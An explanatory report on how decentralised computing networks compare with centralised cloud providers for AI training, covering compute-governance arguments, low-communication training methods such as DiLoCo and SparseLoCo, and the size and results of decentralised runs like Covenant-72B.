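# Decentralised computing networks and centralised cloud providers for AI: who can monitor, stop and misuse advanced workloads

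## What centralised, distributed and decentralised computing mean

Companies train and run most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models in large data centres, and a handful of firms own most of the data centres capable of this. A smaller amount of this work runs on computers that belong to many independent owners and are connected over the ordinary internet. The difference interests people who study AI regulation because many proposals for overseeing advanced AI start with who holds the hardware, where it is and who is using it.

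### Training, inference and the machines behind them

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, each of which is in practice a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, computers repeatedly pass batches of data through the network, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which a computer calculates the answer to a question a fragment of a word at a time. Some developers release "open-weight" models, publishing the weights so that anybody can download and run them. Others keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model.

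"Compute" means both the computing power that this takes and the chips that supply it. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers such as 3.14. The total FLOP used in training measures the size of a run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a machine. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both measures. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) says the order required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and companies to report clusters of chips capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach the training threshold. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their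 time waiting for data.

One training run needs far more compute than one answer from the finished model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single running copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, while training and serving an advanced model at scale takes tens of thousands. But popular models have so many users that most AI compute goes to inference, or running finished models. Amazon's cloud division once estimated that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload.

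The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first designed to draw images but which also suit neural networks. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" only for high-end data-centre chips. Gaming cards do similar arithmetic but have less memory and slower links to other chips, and some designs for decentralised networks include them. Few developers own enough AI chips to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Most rent them from a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers in its own data centres. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market, and the industry calls them hyperscalers.

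Until recently, a large training run more or less had to take place in one building. The usual method gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own slice of the data, and the copies must merge their adjustments after every batch. Special cabling makes this quick inside a data centre, but over an ordinary internet connection the chips would be idle most of the time. Newer algorithms let the copies exchange much less data, often by a factor of as much as 500 according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). These algorithms opened two quite different possibilities, which much of the paper tries to distinguish.

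### One company with many sites, or many owners

Kryś and colleagues classify training runs by how many locations the computers are in and how many parties contribute them. Grok 3 counts as centralised because one party, Elon Musk's company xAI, trained it in one location. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres but directed the whole run, which they call distributed training. Their example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, a model that the startup Prime Intellect trained on contributors' machines on different continents. They put a question mark against a fourth type, in which many parties contribute machines in one location, and give no example of it.

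"Distributed" originally meant training on more than one GPU. Every frontier run now fits that description, so the paper proposes to reuse the word for runs that one company spreads over several sites. It treats decentralised training separately because the two practices share their algorithms and little else. Companies spread a run over several sites mainly because of electricity. By the paper's figures, the largest runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more, which is very hard to obtain in a single location. The people behind decentralised training mostly want models that their contributors own collectively, and a counterweight to the hyperscalers. In the slides for their talk, Kryś and colleagues call these motives mainly "ideological". The two practices also differ in that a distributed run has a company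 in charge that a regulator can contact, inspect or fine, while a decentralised run may not.

The term "decentralised" has no settled meaning. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, applies it to a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen large sites. Epoch AI's later article, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), says that most people instead picture thousands of small data centres or individuals pooling their spare machines.

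Confusing distributed with decentralised computing can mislead. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports the worry that governments will lose track of who can train frontier models, and the reply from two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, that this fear is overstated. They point out that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could deliver the compute for a frontier model, even across several locations, so there are few firms to watch. This is a good answer about distributed training, but it assumes concentrated ownership, so it does not by itself settle what would happen if the number of owners grew as well as the number of data centres.

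### Who controls a network

The number of sites and parties does not show who controls a network. Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training partly by the absence of a central coordinating entity, but in their slides they mark this as "to be achieved", and in the paper they concede that no training protocol had become fully decentralised. They also describe two kinds of centre, either of which a network could remove while keeping the other. One is a single server through which all copies of the model merge. The other is an organisation that tells each machine what to do, monitors it and manages the resources.

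*A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, an MIT Media Lab paper by Singh, Lu and colleagues, also treats coordination, payment and the checking of contributions as separate problems. It therefore seems more useful to ask who owns a network's machines, who admits new ones, who coordinates the work, who pays, and who can change the software. The table gives typical answers for four cases, though some networks differ.

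| | Hyperscaler | Volunteer science project | Marketplace for rented GPUs | Peer-to-peer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines? | The company | Members of the public | Independent data centres and individuals | The participants |
| Who admits new ones? | The company | Anyone who installs the program can join | The marketplace operator, under its listing rules | Nobody; any machine that follows the protocol can join |
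| Who coordinates the work? | The company assigns machines, the customer directs the job | The project's own servers | The operator matches the two sides, the customer directs the job | The machines, among themselves |
| Who pays? | Customers | Volunteers, through their electricity bills | Customers pay the owners, and the operator takes a fee | Participants bear their own costs, or the network pays them, often in a cryptocurrency |
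| Who can change the software? | The company, and the customer for its own job | The project's staff | The operator, and the customer for its own job | Developers propose changes, and each owner decides whether to install them |

Spreading a job over five sites barely changes who can monitor, stop or misuse it if a hyperscaler is running the job. Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates proteins on the public's computers. Its ownership is about as dispersed as in any project, and simply counting sites and parties would group it with INTELLECT-1. But its machines do whatever work the project's servers send them, which makes it similar to a company data centre in that respect. Singh and colleagues say such projects also lack sophisticated ways to verify or reward contributions.

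A marketplace also spreads ownership across many parties, but each rental can be as centralised as any other. One customer might rent machines from ten owners, link them, and direct a training run that none of the owners knows about. The division by sites and parties does not handle this case well, because the machines have many owners but one party controls the run.

The peer-to-peer column comes closest to what advocates mean by decentralisation. In the design Kryś and colleagues describe, a new node (one participant's machine or group of machines) can join without anyone's approval, which makes the network "permissionless". The node proves cryptographically that it has done its share, and other nodes, known as validators, check the proof. In networks that pay participants, the validators' verdicts influence who earns what. Nodes merge their copies of the model directly with one another.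 If one fails, the others reorganise and carry on, and a replacement can collect what it needs from its peers. But someone still writes the software, and most node owners will probably install what the main developers release. Even Singh and colleagues, who want networks with no coordinator, propose well-resourced "super-nodes" to enforce safeguards.

Many real systems combine central and local control. In federated learning, hospitals or other institutions train a shared model without handing over their data. A central coordinator sends the model to each site, which trains it on its own records and returns only the updates. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's federated learning software, FLARE, also lets each site write its own rules on security, privacy and the use of its machines, which the software applies automatically. Coordination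 is therefore central, but each site has something like a veto over what happens on its premises.

Mesh computing, a term from the same discussions, describes how devices connect. Each device links directly to others nearby and passes on their traffic, so no hub carries everything. A company could build a mesh entirely from its own equipment, and the answer to all five questions would then be that company. Writers also use the term loosely for pools of phones, laptops and other small devices. *Can decentralized phone networks power the AI revolution?* (Comben, 2026) reports that one such network, Acurast, claims to have signed up more than 335,000 smartphones, of which about 40,000 are fully active on an average day. Its co-founder compares the active phones to about 2,340 high-end servers, though nobody outside the company appears to have checked this. He also acknowledges that phones have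 limited memory. Sastry and colleagues did not expect chips of this class to suit the most powerful models, which need many chips with fast links between them. Knowing how many people own the phones is also not enough to establish who coordinates them.

### Why regulators look at compute

Building a model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control compute more easily than the other three, and they give four reasons.

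Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because of their size and power use. The clusters the paper describes in early 2024 held tens of thousands of chips, drew up to dozens of megawatts and filled buildings the size of several football fields. A cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Such buildings need permits and power contracts, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. It acknowledges that detection has limits. An owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Finding the building also does not reveal what runs in it, since most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. The owner would have to monitor customers and report on them, which would intrude on their privacy.

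Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. Data and algorithms are different, because people can copy a published file at almost no cost, even after its author has taken down the original. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

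Compute can be quantified in a way that a research team's talent cannot. An inspector can count a cluster's chips, look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, and work out how large a training run the cluster could complete in a given time. This makes it possible to set a compute threshold, a rule that applies to a model once its training has used more than a stated number of FLOP.

Finally, few firms supply it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. NVIDIA had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU designs when the paper appeared. New suppliers would need years and billions of dollars to enter.

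The paper argues that these features could let governments see who is developing advanced AI, steer computing power towards some uses and away from others, and enforce rules. It adds in a footnote that decentralised training might undermine detectability if it became more viable.

### The argument

From that footnote and remarks like it in later work, one can assemble an argument that few authors set out in full:

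1. Oversight of advanced AI relies on a few large, identifiable sites and operators.
2. People can carry out the same workloads without those sites and operators.
3. No other control would do the job.
4. So distribution makes oversight harder.

Epoch AI comes close to saying that AI oversight relies on large sites. Its 2025 article says that many proposals for monitoring and regulating AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier. The 2023 US order relied on large sites too, since it made a cluster reportable only if it was in a single data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the physical detectability of frontier training runs "the foundational premise of compute governance", and says that it could erode within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. All three sources concern training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes compute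 governance as currently practised as governance of training, with little control over what happens when people use the finished model. Where oversight never covered a workload, moving that workload to a decentralised network does not reduce oversight.

The claim that decentralised networks can run the same workloads as centralised providers comes mostly from people who design such networks. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents its protocol as an attack on the bottleneck that makes compute governable. It argues that networks of smaller actors can train capable models if developers can break training into pieces that suit consumer machines. *Decentralized Training Looms*, by Pluralis Research, a company in this business, says there is no core technical obstacle to this. Neither source settles how large such a model could be, so neither shows that these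 networks can handle workloads of the size that concerns oversight. What is feasible may also differ between training a model and running one.

The claim that no other control would work is the least defended, though the argument depends heavily on it. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on the use of models would not protect against the most severe risks, because a copy can run on relatively little hardware and its holder can pass it on. They say regulators therefore also need to watch development, and that compute is the most feasible thing to watch. This partly supports the claim, but it does not show that large data centres are the only place to watch compute, since the same chips leave a few factories before they reach any owner.

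In the conclusion, "distribution" may mean one company with many sites or many owners with no company in charge, and the argument could hold for one and fail for the other. Kryś and colleagues raise the prospect of a system with no off switch because of the second possibility. To justify the word "harder", one only needs to show that the remaining controls would cost more or catch less than the present ones. Concluding that oversight would fail requires the stricter claim that nothing else would work.

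## How a model is trained over ordinary internet connections

The usual method of training an advanced model needs far more bandwidth than an internet subscription provides, so communication is the first obstacle to training one without large data centres. Since 2023 researchers have found several ways to reduce the traffic, which combined can cut it by factors in the thousands. However, a model trained with these methods usually learns somewhat less from the same amount of compute.

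### Why training normally needs fast links

In the usual method, called data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and its own slice of every batch. Each group uses its slice to calculate a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows which way and how strongly to adjust that parameter. The groups then average their gradients and make the same adjustment to every copy. Without the averaging, the copies would become increasingly different, and the run would produce many poorly trained models instead of one good one.

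Epoch AI calculates how long this would take over a home connection for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At 32 bits per number, one gradient comes to about 21 trillion bits. A typical consumer can upload 60 megabits per second (Mbps), so sending the gradient takes about four days, and receiving the averaged result at the same speed takes another four. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. At eight days each, the updates would take some 5,000 years for communication alone. If the nodes had to finish each exchange within ten minutes, they could train a model with at most about 600 million parameters.

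Links inside a data centre typically carry 200 to 400 gigabits per second with delays of a few microseconds, according to the cloud company Verda's *Datacenter-as-a-Computer (DaaC) and the Path to Global-DaaC for LLM Training*. Each link is therefore several thousand times as fast as the home connection, and a large cluster has thousands of links running in parallel.

Distance also adds a delay that extra bandwidth does not remove. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher, told Transformer that data in optical fibre moves at two-thirds the speed of light and that every connection on the way adds a fixed delay. Over 1,000 kilometres, the fibre alone adds about 5 milliseconds each way, roughly a thousand times the delay inside a data centre. This matters when chips update each other several times a second. Erdil thought it almost impossible to train a frontier model across a network of ordinary computers.

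A company with enough money can avoid much of this problem by buying faster connections. StorageReview reports that one owner has joined two clusters 52 miles apart with a link of 111.2 terabits per second. At that speed, the gradient in Epoch AI's example would cross in about a fifth of a second. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, partly by splitting the messages between them into chunks and sending these while the chips were calculating. Epoch AI notes that Google used ordinary data parallelism to split the training of its Gemini 2.5 model among nearby buildings. These methods do not help people whose machines are on household broadband, who need to send less data instead.

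### DiLoCo, step by step

Much of the later work builds on a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed at Google DeepMind. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". Each copy of the model trains alone for a while, and the copies merge only occasionally. One round goes like this:

1. Every node starts from the same parameters, θ. A node here can be one machine or a whole data centre, as long as it can hold and train a full copy.
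2. Each node trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, in the normal way and without contacting the others. Douillard and colleagues settled on H = 500. Node i ends up with parameters θᵢ.
3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. Researchers call the result a pseudo-gradient, because the next steps treat it as if it were a gradient.
4. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients. With m nodes, Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ) / m.
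5. An "outer optimiser", a rule for turning the average into a change, updates the old parameters. Every node receives the result as its new θ, and the next round begins.

The outer optimiser in DiLoCo is Nesterov momentum, a standard technique that keeps a running total, v, of past changes. In its usual form it consists of two lines:

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here μ sets how much of the old total is kept each round, and η, the outer learning rate, sets the size of the step. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) used μ = 0.9 and tried values of η between 0.2 and 1.

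Suppose a model had a single parameter with the value 1.00, and two nodes moved it to 0.90 and 0.96. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the new value is 0.93, the mean of the two nodes' values. With μ = 0.9 and η = 0.8, the first round moves the parameter by about 0.11, and a second round with the same average moves it by about 0.15. Momentum therefore produces larger steps when successive rounds push the parameter in the same direction. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly by comparison. The theory is less developed than the practice, since a pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, as Charles and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

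The first experiments were small, with models of 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main one, eight nodes continued training a partly trained model of 150 million parameters, merging every 500 steps. It reached a perplexity of 15.02 on text it had not seen. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Data parallelism with the same compute and data reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. Using the same compute to make eight times as many updates, one after another, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

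Adding nodes helped much less. Going from 8 nodes to 64 multiplied the compute and data by eight, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96. Part of the reason is probably the model's size rather than DiLoCo, because a small model gains little from very large batches under any method. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to combine thousands of home computers by giving each its own copy of the model.

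### Sending less in each exchange

DiLoCo reduces how often the nodes communicate. The nodes can also send less data each time. The simplest way is quantisation, which means rounding each number so that it takes fewer bits. The INTELLECT-1 run used 8 bits per number instead of 32, and Streaming DiLoCo, a later variant, used 4, which allows only sixteen possible values.

Sparsification leaves most of the numbers out altogether. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how they trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with a method of this kind, SparseLoCo. It divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block, ignoring plus and minus signs when ranking them. On its own, this would be a crude rule, because a parameter that needed small but steady adjustments might never get any. Each node therefore keeps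 a record, e, of what it has not yet sent, and adds it in the next time:

sent = Q(Top-k(βe + Δ))

new e = βe + Δ − sent

Top-k picks the largest numbers, Q rounds them to 2 bits, and β, set to 0.95 in this run, makes old leftovers fade slowly. In this process, known as error feedback, a change too small to send in one round can accumulate until it ranks among the largest in its block.

Each of the 64 numbers sent from a block takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to identify its position among the block's 4,096 numbers, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending the full block at 32 bits per number would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. The nodes also merged only every 30 steps, so in total they sent about 4,400 times less data than they would have with ordinary data parallelism.

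By the same arithmetic, one compressed update for the 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 gigabytes, which a 60 Mbps line can upload in under five minutes. Downloading takes longer, because each participant fetches the updates of all the contributors selected for that round and averages them itself. That would be about 40 gigabytes per round with twenty contributors and 2 terabytes with a thousand. The design therefore seems better suited to dozens of powerful participants than to thousands of weak ones. For this run, Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 data-centre GPUs. Participants exchanged updates through storage at the internet company Cloudflare, so the run still depended on a large company's servers even though anyone could join.

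Nodes using plain DiLoCo send nothing for a long time and then have to send everything at once. In the INTELLECT-1 run, according to Epoch AI, nodes calculated for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes merging, so their chips sat idle for about 16 per cent of the time. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a method that spreads the traffic out by dividing the parameters into several fragments, which the nodes merge at different moments. The nodes keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the merged version a few steps late. A short delay makes little difference to quality, according to Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that a good schedule of this kind would have let the INTELLECT-1 network train a model about twice as large.

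### The 5,000-year example again

With 500 local steps between merges, the 235,000 updates in Epoch AI's example require 470 exchanges. With 4-bit numbers, each exchange takes about 25 hours instead of eight days. Together, these changes cut traffic by a factor of 500 × 8 = 4,000 and reduce the total transfer time from some 5,000 years to about 16 months. On a connection of 1 gigabit per second in both directions, the transfers would take about a month, and much of that time could overlap with the calculation.

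This arithmetic covers only communication. It leaves out the quality lost by merging rarely and rounding coarsely, and the time spent on computation. Still, it suggests that bandwidth is closer to a limitation developers can trade off against others than to the absolute barrier it once seemed.

Memory then becomes the bigger constraint for small participants, because every method described so far requires each node to hold the whole model. A model with 671 billion parameters takes up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and training needs much more memory for gradients and optimiser state. This is feasible for a small data centre but not for a gaming computer.

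### Splitting the model itself

One way around the memory limit is pipeline parallelism, which gives each node only part of the model. A neural network calculates in successive layers, so one node can hold the first few layers, the next node the following few, and so on. Each node receives numbers, called activations, from the node before it, runs them through its own layers and passes the result on. Gradients travel back along the same chain.

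Nodes that send activations over the internet spend a smaller share of their time communicating when the model is larger. If the layers become twice as wide, each token produces twice as many activations to send but requires about four times as much calculation. Epoch AI credits this observation to Ryabinin and colleagues, whose 2023 system, SWARM, trains models by sending activations between nodes in this way. Epoch AI also cites SWARM as evidence that good engineering can cope with a changing collection of unequal machines.

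The traffic is still considerable. Covenant-72B's layers are 8,192 numbers wide. If a model of that width ran as a pipeline, with 16 bits per activation, a 60 Mbps line could carry the activations for about 460 tokens per second between nodes. A trillion tokens would take about 70 years to pass through a single pipeline, not counting the gradients sent back. A network could run many pipelines at once, but it would then also have to merge their copies of the model.

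Pluralis Research's method, Protocol Models, restricts the activations so that a much shorter list of numbers can represent them. Epoch AI puts the reduction at up to 100 times, which would cut the 70 years to about eight months. Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-parameter model with this method and a 7.5-billion-parameter one on a network of volunteers. Unlike DiLoCo, which leaves the model's design alone, the method constrains the model during training. A pipeline also needs a steady flow of data between its nodes, while DiLoCo's nodes can work independently for hours.

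*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* describes a method that removes the exchange of activations during training. Each block of layers is trained separately to recover the correct output from a version with random noise added, so a node can work on its block without waiting for the others. On a small text dataset, the method reached an error of 1.359, against about 1.32 for ordinary training. In a simulated network, the error was 1.910 when all updates arrived in time, 1.913 when 86 per cent did, and 2.290 when only 22 per cent did. The protocol's developers ran these tests themselves and used small models, so it is hard to know whether the method would work on models large enough to be useful.

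### Why reinforcement learning suits loose networks

All of these methods are for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers now usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

Much of the work is generating the attempts, which nodes can do without communicating with one another. Each node needs a fairly recent copy of the model and sends back text. A 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter is 64 gigabytes, which takes nearly two and a half hours to download at 60 Mbps. An attempt 10,000 tokens long is only some tens of kilobytes and uploads in a fraction of a second. Nodes would spend most of their time waiting if they had to download a new copy after every update, so developers let them use a copy that is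 typically two to five updates old. This approach, called asynchronous reinforcement learning, lets a node download the next copy while still working with the last one.

Epoch AI describes Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 as the largest decentralised run of this type. It used more than 800 nodes to improve QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect discarded any group of attempts that all scored the same, because it couldn't be used to tell which approach works better. The run therefore had to generate more attempts for each update, which shifted even more of the work to generation, the part that suits a loosely connected network. The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model.

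Transformer warns that a shift towards reinforcement learning could make it harder for governments to keep track of who is training frontier models. The concern seems reasonable, because the generating nodes don't need fast links or contact with one another. But the method requires a capable model that somebody has already pre-trained and made available. Prime Intellect also ran INTELLECT-3, a larger project of the same kind, in a centralised setting, which suggests that a company able to get a proper cluster may well prefer one, even though a loose network can do the work.

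### What the savings cost

Charles and colleagues have measured most carefully how much quality DiLoCo loses. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with 30 local steps between merges, and compared them with ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of data. With eight nodes, DiLoCo's error on unseen text was 3.9 per cent higher for the smallest model and 1.1 per cent higher for the largest. With two nodes, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training for the largest model, and did so again for two further models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. It did better even with a single node, where it saves no communication, apparently because the occasional momentum step is useful in itself.

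Error falls slowly as compute is added, so closing even a gap of about 1 per cent takes considerable extra compute. Epoch AI concludes from the paper that going from one node to eight has about the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. A rough calculation from the paper's figures gives a similar number. Between the 1.3-billion-parameter model and the 2.4-billion one, compute rose by a factor of about 3.4 and error fell by about 5.5 per cent. At that rate, closing the 1.5 per cent gap between one node and eight for the larger model would take about 1.4 times the compute.

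Epoch AI then extrapolates what it calls "naively" to 10,000 nodes and arrives at a factor of 6. This number follows if every eightfold increase in nodes adds another factor of 1.5, since 10,000 is about 8 to the power of 4.4, and 1.5 to the same power is about 6. The estimate deserves little confidence because Charles and colleagues' measurements stop at eight nodes. It could be too high for large models, because the gap narrowed as models grew, or too low, because nodes on home connections would need to merge much less often than every 30 steps and also compress heavily. Few people have tested all these techniques together at scale.

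A factor of 6 would make a run much more expensive but not impossible, because participants could train for longer or add more machines. The evidence from real runs is mildly encouraging for them. INTELLECT-1 used 100 local steps and 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI rates it about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period trained with a similar amount of compute.

The penalty also means that a rule based on a compute threshold would apply to less capable models when they are trained on a decentralised network. If the penalty were a factor of 6, the network would need 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match a model that a company could train in one place with 10²⁶ FLOP. This helps a regulator only if they can find out how much compute the network used.

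### Large firms gain from the same methods

Most of the techniques above also help companies that own large data centres, and some came from those companies. Google DeepMind and Meta have published a good deal of research on decentralised training. Epoch AI says a key motive is to reuse older hardware and keep a training run going when machines fail.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* is mainly about chip failures. Its team included several of the people who worked on DiLoCo and the measurements of its quality. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In ordinary training all the chips work in step, so each failure interrupts all of them. The original DiLoCo has a similar weakness, because every node waits for the slowest one before merging.

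Decoupled DiLoCo divides the cluster into groups, each with its own copy of the model, and connects them to a central synchroniser. Once a minimum number of groups has sent updates, the synchroniser merges the updates it has received. In most of the experiments the minimum was one, and the synchroniser waited briefly for the others. The synchroniser gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and a group that drops out can catch up and rejoin later.

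In a simulation of 1.2 million chips in eight groups, the cluster spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for a version of ordinary training that can continue on the remaining healthy chips after a failure. Models trained by the two methods scored about the same on text and image tests. The experiments used only thousands of physical chips and simulated the failures of a larger cluster, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters. The result is therefore good evidence that the method works at modest size, but weaker evidence that it would work for a frontier run.

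Two other experiments show why a large company would want this. In one, the team added spare chips to a run whenever they became available, as might happen at night when fewer customers are using them. With up to four times the usual number of groups for part of the run, training took 62 per cent of the normal time, compared with 80 per cent for ordinary data parallelism. In the other, two generations of Google's AI chips trained one model together, although the slowest groups were 18 per cent slower than the fastest. The paper mentions combining spare capacity across distant locations. Decentralised networks have a similar aim, but use other people's machines. Google can do this with its own machines, and the synchroniser leaves one organisation in charge of the whole run.

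Better algorithms make it possible to train over slow links, but they do not necessarily help open networks catch up with hyperscalers, which can use the same algorithms on far more chips and with much faster links between sites. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to keep building efficient data centres instead of training over the internet. It considers bandwidth a smaller obstacle for decentralised developers than gathering enough compute.

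## How large decentralised networks are and could become

Independent computer owners have trained several language models together over the internet, but with far less compute than frontier companies use. The largest run of this kind, Covenant-72B, took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the biggest frontier runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4, had used about 1,000 times as much compute as the biggest decentralised ones. People can therefore pre-train a model without a large data centre, but nobody appears to have trained one near the frontier this way yet.

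### The main runs

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For INTELLECT-1, this gives 6 × 10 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens = 6 × 10²² FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. The table applies the rule to the other runs.

Lidin and colleagues give details of INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Consilience 40B, a model from the company Nous Research. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, and Pluralis lists its other runs in *What is Agora?*. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) gives the number of GPUs that took part in Node0-7.5B. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) reports on a run by the company Macrocosmos.

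| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 nodes at once, with 112 H100 chips | Approved participants |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | – | Approved participants |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 2 × 10²¹ | Over 1,700 GPUs in total | Anyone |
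| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Up to 20 per round, at least 70 in total | Anyone with about eight B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | 330 contributor nodes in total, plus the company's own | Anyone whose machine passed the company's checks |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 GPUs | Not open |
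| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | – | Community contributors |

The number of parameters and the number of participants are poor guides to how much compute a run used. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about 700 times less compute, because it stopped after two days. Node0-7.5B had far more machines than any other run in the table but used about 290 times less compute than Covenant-72B.

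Training compute is not a reliable guide to a model's quality. Lidin and colleagues tested several decentralised models on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects. Consilience 40B scored 24.2 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, although it had used about five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which scored 32.7 per cent. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a centralised model trained with only slightly more compute than INTELLECT-1, scored 41.7 per cent.

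### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B did much better. The company Covenant AI organised the run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency for AI work. Training began on 12 September 2025 with a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*. The finished model was trained on about 1.1 trillion.

In each round, the peers trained separately for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, which they compressed with SparseLoCo. Their chips were busy training about 94.5 per cent of the time, a clear improvement on INTELLECT-1, even though this model was seven times as large. On average, around 24 peers submitted updates each round, and the network used updates from about 17 of them.

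Finding enough peers seems to have been harder than connecting them. Fewer took part than planned, so the organisers lengthened the training schedule to reach the token target, holding the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B and 65.5 for K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that the LLM360 project trained in an ordinary cluster. But it beat Llama 2 70B on only two of the seven tests that Lidin and colleagues report for the base models, and K2 on only three. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 80.6, compared with 84.3 for Llama 2 70B.

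By the same rule of thumb, training Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP and training K2 about 5.5 × 10²³, so Covenant-72B achieved roughly similar results with somewhat less compute. This is encouraging for the training method, but the comparison isn't controlled, and Lidin and colleagues caution that the models differ in data and training recipe. Developers have learned a lot about choosing training data since Llama 2, and the last part of Covenant-72B's pre-training used a selected mixture of data that included mathematics, code and instructions.

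Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, more than two and a half years before Covenant-72B appeared. Matching it shows that an open network can produce a usable model, but one far from the best available in 2026.

The hardware matters just as much for oversight. A machine with eight B200s is a data-centre server, although BlockEden's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* describes the participants as anonymous miners "on home internet connections". Cruz, who works on a rival design, says such a server rents for about $50 an hour and that almost nobody can join on those terms, whatever the protocol allows.

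At that price, the run would have cost about $1.6 million, assuming 17 peers worked for 80 days, which is roughly the duration implied by the reported speed. Twenty such peers have 160 chips in total, so Covenant-72B used about twenty small clusters, most of them probably in data centres, instead of one modest cluster. This is good evidence that a run doesn't need a large site, but it is only weak evidence about what household computers can do.

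### What consumer machines can do

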